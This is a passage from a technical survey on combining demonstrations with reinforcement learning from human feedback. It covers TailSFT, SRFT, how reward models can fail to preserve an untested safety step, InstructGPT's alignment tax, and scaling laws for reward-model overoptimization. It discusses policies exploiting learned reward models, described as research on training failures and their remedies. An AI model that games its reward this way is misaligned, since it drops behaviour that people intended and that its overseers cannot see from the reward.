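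Extra passes through the demonstrations could do lasting damage by making the full reply rarer in the policy's samples. Suppose they cut its probability from 10% to 0.1%. By the sampling formula, the share of eight-reply groups that contain a full reply would fall from 57% to less than 1%. The reward would be the same, but training would provide evidence for the full reply far less often.

Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT to prevent this loss. Before SFT begins, TailSFT records how well the model predicts each demonstration. During training, it skips the demonstrations in each batch whose predictions have improved most since then and trains on the rest. Once the model produces a response often enough for reinforcement learning to find it, making that response more likely only takes probability away from alternatives.

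TailSFT was tested on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with several sets of mathematics and programming data. It improved pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed. Some of the resulting models then underwent identical reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on MBPP+, a set of Python problems, with standard SFT first and TailSFT second in each cell.

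| Demonstrations | pass@1 after SFT | pass@16 after SFT | pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0% / 51.4% | 74.7% / 78.8% | 69.6% / 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4% / 54.6% | 75.3% / 78.7% | 70.5% / 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% / 55.8% | 81.2% / 82.4% | 74.7% / 76.3% |

In all three rows, the model that looked worse after SFT was better at the end. A designer who picks an SFT model by its average quality can therefore pick the wrong one. An average, such as the reward score used to choose InstructGPT's final SFT model, doesn't measure how often a model gives its rarer, better responses.

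In the two-reply example, TailSFT would stop training on brief replies once the model had learned them and give more weight to the full ones. This would improve coverage without anyone deciding which reply is better. But the method can preserve only what the demonstrators or the pretrained model already do. Malladi and colleagues assume that the demonstrators give rewarded responses a reasonable probability, which can be false when the conflict is serious. If no demonstrator wrote a full reply, learning their whole range of behavior would not help the policy find one.

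### Keeping demonstrations in use

Some methods use demonstrations throughout reinforcement learning instead of only before it. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on demonstrations and its own attempts at the same time. It applies a reinforcement learning loss to both, and also an imitation loss to the demonstrations. It adjusts the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning according to the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are.

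The starting point was again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5% |
| SRFT | 59.1% |

The order used in the role split clearly beats the reverse order, which erased most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Niu and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they returned to imitation at the end. SRFT, which runs the two stages together, scores 6.6 points higher than the usual sequence. It also differs in other ways, including its losses and weighting, so the gap is not due only to combining the stages. In a simpler test, Fu and colleagues added the imitation loss to the reinforcement learning loss, and the model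 also learned more efficiently than with the sequence.

They suggest that SFT moves the model too far. They tracked how the models' output probabilities changed and found that reinforcement learning after SFT produced a better model that was closer to the original pretrained one, so the second stage apparently undid some of the first. Models with a long SFT stage also got temporarily worse when reinforcement learning began, perhaps because they were forgetting what they had learned from the demonstrations.

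An imitation loss that stays on has a cost when demonstrations and the reward disagree. Suppose a designer trains the two-reply policy on the sum of its expected reward and an imitation term with weight $w$, which rewards it for predicting the demonstrations. The share $p$ of full replies settles where the two pulls cancel:

$$2\,p(1-p) = w\,(p - 0.1).$$

With $w = 1$, the full reply gets 59%, and with $w = 0.1$ it gets 96%. It reaches 100% only if the imitation term disappears. Similarly, the Atari agents' score in Enduro improved as the imitation loss faded. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations were other models' solutions to mathematics problems, and the reward was for a correct answer, so imitation and the reward mostly pushed the policy in the same direction.

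Some methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues shorten the search by letting the policy finish an expert's partial solution. In the ten-step problem above, where each step succeeds 25% of the time, showing the policy the first six steps raises its chance of finishing correctly from about one in a million to one in 256. Unified fine-tuning (UFT) is a similar method that trains on both the expert's opening and the policy's continuation, and gradually withdraws the opening as training proceeds.

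These results count against switching completely from demonstrations to reinforcement learning at a fixed point, but not against keeping demonstrations out of the reward, since correct answers still define the reward in SRFT. For a designer who expects some conflict, a hint that gradually disappears is safer than a permanent imitation loss because it no longer pulls the policy toward the demonstrators by the end of training.

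### What carries over to rewards from comparisons

All the experiments in this section reward success that can be checked directly, such as a correct answer or a working program. None uses a reward learned from people's comparisons, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold when demonstrations start the policy and comparisons define the reward.

The sampling limit does apply here, both to the outputs that raters compare and to the replies that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, or about 297,000 at most. A type of reply with a probability of one in a million would have had at most a 26% chance of appearing among them.

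When a checker gives every wrong answer the same score, a group of wrong answers has zero advantage and the policy learns nothing from it. A reward model instead gives a group of brief replies slightly different scores, and GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by the scores' standard deviation. Training then continues, but it moves the policy toward the highest-scoring kind of brief reply. If slightly longer replies score slightly higher, the policy can reach the full reply in small steps. But training can also reinforce errors in the reward model's scores, and in the Llama 2 project the reward model was much less reliable on pairs of replies close in quality.

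How the sharpening results apply here depends on why people disagree. Conflicts over length, tone or caution usually involve behavior that the SFT model already produces occasionally, as with the full reply at 10%, so sharpening is enough to resolve them. When demonstrators lack the skill to produce what raters would prefer, the SFT model may hardly ever produce it either, and a better reward won't make up for that. The policy is therefore least likely to find what raters prefer in the cases where comparisons could add the most to the demonstrations.

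The evidence on training without a penalty is the hardest to apply. Unlike a program that checks answers, a reward model loses accuracy if the policy moves far enough, so a designer who uses comparisons usually has to keep some penalty or keep collecting new judgments. A policy that starts from demonstrations and gets its reward from comparisons therefore probably has less freedom to move than the experiments above suggest.

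Before reinforcement learning begins, a designer can estimate how often the SFT model already produces the desired behavior. If raters read 3,000 samples on one kind of question and never find it, the model very likely produces it less than 0.1% of the time on such questions. In that case, a few demonstrations of it would probably help more than thousands of further comparisons between replies that lack it.

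## What happens to demonstrated behavior the reward never saw

Training can keep a demonstrated habit that raters dislike. It can also remove something demonstrators always did for good reason, because no comparison tested it and the reward doesn't drop when it's missing.

### A safety step that no comparison tests

Suppose a model answers questions about medicines, and every demonstrator asks what else the person is taking before suggesting a dose. The SFT model learns this step and leaves it out of only one reply in 1,000. Raters then compare pairs of its replies. In almost every pair, both replies include the step, so the raters choose between them for other reasons, such as clarity.

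Write the reward of a reply as $q(y) + c\,s(y)$, where $s(y)$ is 1 if the reply includes the step and 0 if it doesn't, $c$ is the value of the step, and $q(y)$ covers everything else. When both replies include the step, Bradley–Terry gives

$$\sigma\big([q(y_w)+c]-[q(y_l)+c]\big) = \sigma\big(q(y_w)-q(y_l)\big).$$

The value of the step, $c$, cancels, so the comparisons fit equally well whether it is 10, 0 or −10, and adding more pairs of this kind would not narrow the range. Brown and colleagues similarly worry that training in stages may never use information found only in demonstrations.

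Adding an unknown constant to every score is harmless. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference action makes the best-fitting reward unique. But this works only if a chain of comparisons connects every reply to the reference. Among 500 pairs from this SFT model, only about one would compare a reply that includes the step with one that doesn't, so there are almost no comparisons connecting the two groups.

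The reward model still scores replies without the step, but it has to extrapolate. If raters usually chose the shorter of two similar replies, for example, it might score a reply 0.5 higher when the step is missing. Only the KL penalty then discourages dropping the step. The table shows the KL optimum for this case next to the two-reply example, where raters want the demonstrated habit removed.

| $\beta$ | Full reply's share in the two-reply example | Medicine replies without the safety step |
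|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 96% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy drops the unwanted habit and almost always keeps the step. But the designer can't find this value by calculation, because it depends on an error of 0.5 that nobody has measured. If the error were 1.5, 64% of replies would lack the step at the same $\beta$. (If the reward model were exactly indifferent to the step, the optimum would include it as often as the SFT model does.)

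New comparisons help only if they are collected while the policy includes the step in some replies and omits it in others. When the policy omits the step half the time, one reply has it and the other lacks it in about half of the new pairs, so raters can compare the two. Once the policy almost always omits it, both replies in nearly every new pair lack it, and $c$ cancels again. The older comparisons are then the only evidence that the step matters.

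*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) offers some support for keeping past data. In a simulation with a small reward model, storing up to 500 past items did not reliably prevent the policy's true performance from collapsing, but keeping the full history brought performance close to the best possible level. A larger reward model also helped. The simulation is too simple to show how much history a language model would need.

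### The abilities InstructGPT lost

Reinforcement learning can damage abilities that the reward does not test, as it did with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model became worse than GPT-3 at several public benchmarks during this stage, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; and translation from French to English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax".

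These abilities came mostly from pretraining, not from the demonstrations, but they could be lost in the same way as the safety step. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, so the reward rarely depended on the skills these benchmarks test.

The remedy was to keep training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The researchers added one term to the KL-penalized objective,

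$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. This term is an imitation loss on ordinary text. It reduced the losses on all the benchmarks and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, with little change in labelers' preferences. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

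A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD. Using GPT-3 as the reference policy gave similar results. One likely reason is that the penalty measures divergence only on the customer prompts used for reinforcement learning, while the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. But pretraining text would not protect the medicine model's safety step, which comes from the demonstrations. The equivalent remedy is to mix in the demonstrations.

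Another result looks more like the loss of a demonstrated behavior. When people rated the models' continuations of potentially offensive text, the SFT model was the least toxic of all the models, including those trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers had told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The reward may therefore have undervalued some restraint that the SFT model had learned. But labelers also liked the SFT model's continuations least, and the researchers suspect that it wrote very short or broken text, which is unlikely to offend.

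Later researchers still consider such losses a problem. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that training after pretraining often degrades earlier abilities, and that the main protection is learning from the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. These findings suggest that reinforcement learning is unlikely to change behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Behavior is less protected when a learned reward gives slightly higher scores to outputs that omit it.

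*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting as the drop in average benchmark performance from the reference policy to the trained one:

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta).$$

Because $F$ is an average, it can be small even when one benchmark falls sharply. If one of ten benchmarks falls by 20 points and the other nine rise by 2, $F$ is only 0.2 points. The same work measures alignment by whether the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in held-out comparisons. If both responses in those pairs contain the safety step, this test also fails to detect that the policy has stopped including it.

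### How far a policy can optimize a learned reward

The summarization project had already found that strong optimization against a reward model makes summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

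They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ and found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2\log d).$$

The first applies when the policy writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks the best, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its training data.

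Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The peak is at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a_2/b_2-1}$ for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, all the improvement is gone once $d$ reaches twice its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, or about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. In terms of KL divergence, that is four times and 7.4 times the value at the peak. The small reward model's score keeps rising long after the gold score starts to fall, so a designer who watches only the learned reward would not see the decline.

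Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to policies moving away from the text the reward model was trained on. They describe this as the learned reward failing to depend on relevant features, and the safety step is one such feature. A similar loss of accuracy let new Atari agents exploit frozen reward models.

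At a given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the small reward model but had no higher gold scores, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty protects the safety step mainly by limiting all change, including change that raters want.

This kind of loss is also hard to detect from the average divergence. Suppose medicine questions make up 1% of prompts and the policy stops including the step entirely. The divergence on those questions rises by $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.07 nats. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

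The gold score probably understates the danger from untested requirements because the gold model was also fitted to human comparisons. If raters never saw the step missing, the gold score may not fall when the policy drops it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures errors in imitating the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people intend.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Penalizing length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

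How much optimization a given number of comparisons can support was still unclear in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

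$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and for any other response the learner's best estimate is the average. It can therefore gain only by choosing among the responses it has seen compared, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

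Because of the square root and logarithm, further improvement requires many more comparisons. If every response were relevant, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take trillions of comparisons. The formula also suggests that a designer can relax the restriction on divergence by only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest model, plain $\log M$ fit about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not test the formula with human raters or with policies that change during training.

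The theory is also too optimistic about untested requirements. It treats a response that nobody has compared as average in expectation, even though a reply without the safety step could be far worse. Setting $K$ by the formula would limit the policy's exposure to reward errors in general, but would not ensure that the policy keeps any particular step.

### An SFT loss as protection against reward errors

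Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that adding an SFT loss to preference training can guard against errors in the reward. They start from a cautious rule: choose the policy that does best under the least favorable reward that still fits the comparisons well. Formally, they look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(r)\Big\}.$$

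The reply $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a baseline policy that the designer chooses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the caution.

If the baseline includes the safety step, this rule keeps the step without anyone having to identify it. A reward that scores replies without the step very low fits the comparisons as well as any other, so the minimum uses that reward. A policy that dropped the step would do badly under it.

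The rule looks hard to compute, but it reduces to a familiar loss. Under some conditions, the maximum and minimum can swap places. The best policy for a fixed reward is then the KL optimum. Writing the reward in terms of that policy, as DPO does, leaves (apart from a constant)

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{baseline}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta).$$

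The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline's replies. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

A small example in the paper shows why DPO needs the extra term. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and A is preferred to B in the only comparison. DPO can minimize its loss by giving B zero probability and splitting the probability equally between A and C, even though C is the worst response. Adding an SFT loss on A removes that solution.

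They prove that the policy's shortfall against a competing policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the candidate rewards include the true one, and that the comparison data cover both the competing policy and the baseline. The data need not cover bad responses, which suits the safety step because the comparisons lack replies that omit it.

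However, the bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. With $R = 2$ the factor is about 70, and with $R = 10$ it is about 485 million. If omitting a step would be disastrous, the true reward must have a wide range to reflect that, and the guarantee is then weak for any realistic number of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The SFT term greatly reduced DPO's tendency to make even preferred responses less likely. With GPT-4 as judge, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other, but each comparison used 150 prompts, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% in the first series and from 15.4% to 15.5% in the second.

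These experiments do not show that demonstrations protect untested requirements, because the SFT term imitated the preferred responses in the comparison data and there was no separate set of demonstrations. In the theory, demonstrations can serve as the baseline, but only if the comparisons cover text like the demonstrations.

The SFT loss preserves mistakes in the demonstrations as readily as required behavior. Using the preferred responses instead of demonstrations helps less than one might expect. In the two-reply example, most pairs contain two brief replies, so a brief reply has to win, and only about 17% of all winners are full replies. At $\beta = 1$, DPO alone gives the full reply a 45% share. Adding an SFT loss on the winners lowers that share to 43% with $\eta = 0.005$, the value used in the experiments, and to 31% with $\eta = 0.1$.

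The SFT loss preserves both a habit of brevity and a necessary safety question, since demonstrators show both consistently. A designer who knows which of these matters can do better than a general imitation loss by taking replies that include the necessary step, deleting it, and asking raters to compare the two versions. The step's value then no longer cancels in the comparison, so the reward model can learn it directly. The SFT loss remains useful only for protecting requirements that nobody has thought to test, though it also preserves some unwanted habits.

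### Scoring demonstrations with the reward model

Before reinforcement learning, a designer can look for trouble by scoring demonstrations that were held out of SFT. For each prompt, the reward model scores the demonstration and several of the SFT model's replies. The scores are comparable only within a prompt, because comparisons never fix the level of reward from one prompt to another. If the demonstrations usually rank near the bottom, the reward disagrees with the demonstrators. Repeating the check during training shows whether the disagreement is growing. (The SFT loss is a poor substitute, because Niu and colleagues proved that it rises with any gain in reward once the SFT model matches the demonstrators.)

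A demonstration can score low for two main reasons. Raters might really prefer the other replies, just as they sometimes prefer model outputs to human-written text. Or the demonstration might be unlike anything in the comparison data, so that its score is mostly extrapolation. The most direct test is to show raters a sample of low-scoring demonstrations alongside the replies that the reward model ranked higher, without revealing which is which. If raters choose the demonstrations, the reward model is wrong, but if they choose the other replies, the demonstrations really do conflict with their preferences. A hundred pairs are enough to estimate how often raters prefer the demonstrations to within about ten percentage points.

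An easier first check is to train several reward models on the same comparisons. If their scores for a demonstration differ widely, the comparisons probably don't determine its score. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Even a confirmed conflict between demonstrators and raters doesn't show who is right. For medical questions, the next step would be to ask a pharmacist, because ordinary raters may not see the reason for a precaution that makes a reply longer.

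Published uses of this check are scarce. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* comes nearest. It shifted the reward so that demonstrations scored zero on average, so a positive average for the policy on the same prompts would mean the reward model rated it above the demonstrators. But the shift was made to normalize the reward, not to look for conflicts, and an average would hide a group of demonstrations with very low scores. The summarization project's test with human-edited summaries is closer in method, because it compared the reward model's choices with people's choices on the same pairs.

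High scores don't show that the reward will preserve required behavior, such as a safety step, because a demonstration can score well for its clarity even if the step adds nothing to its score. A more sensitive check is to score each demonstration with and without the step. If the score stays the same or rises when the step is deleted, the reward doesn't favor keeping it. Raters can then compare the two versions, and their choices become new training data. If raters don't mind the deletion either, more comparisons from them won't protect the step, and the designer needs expert raters or a separate rule that checks for it.
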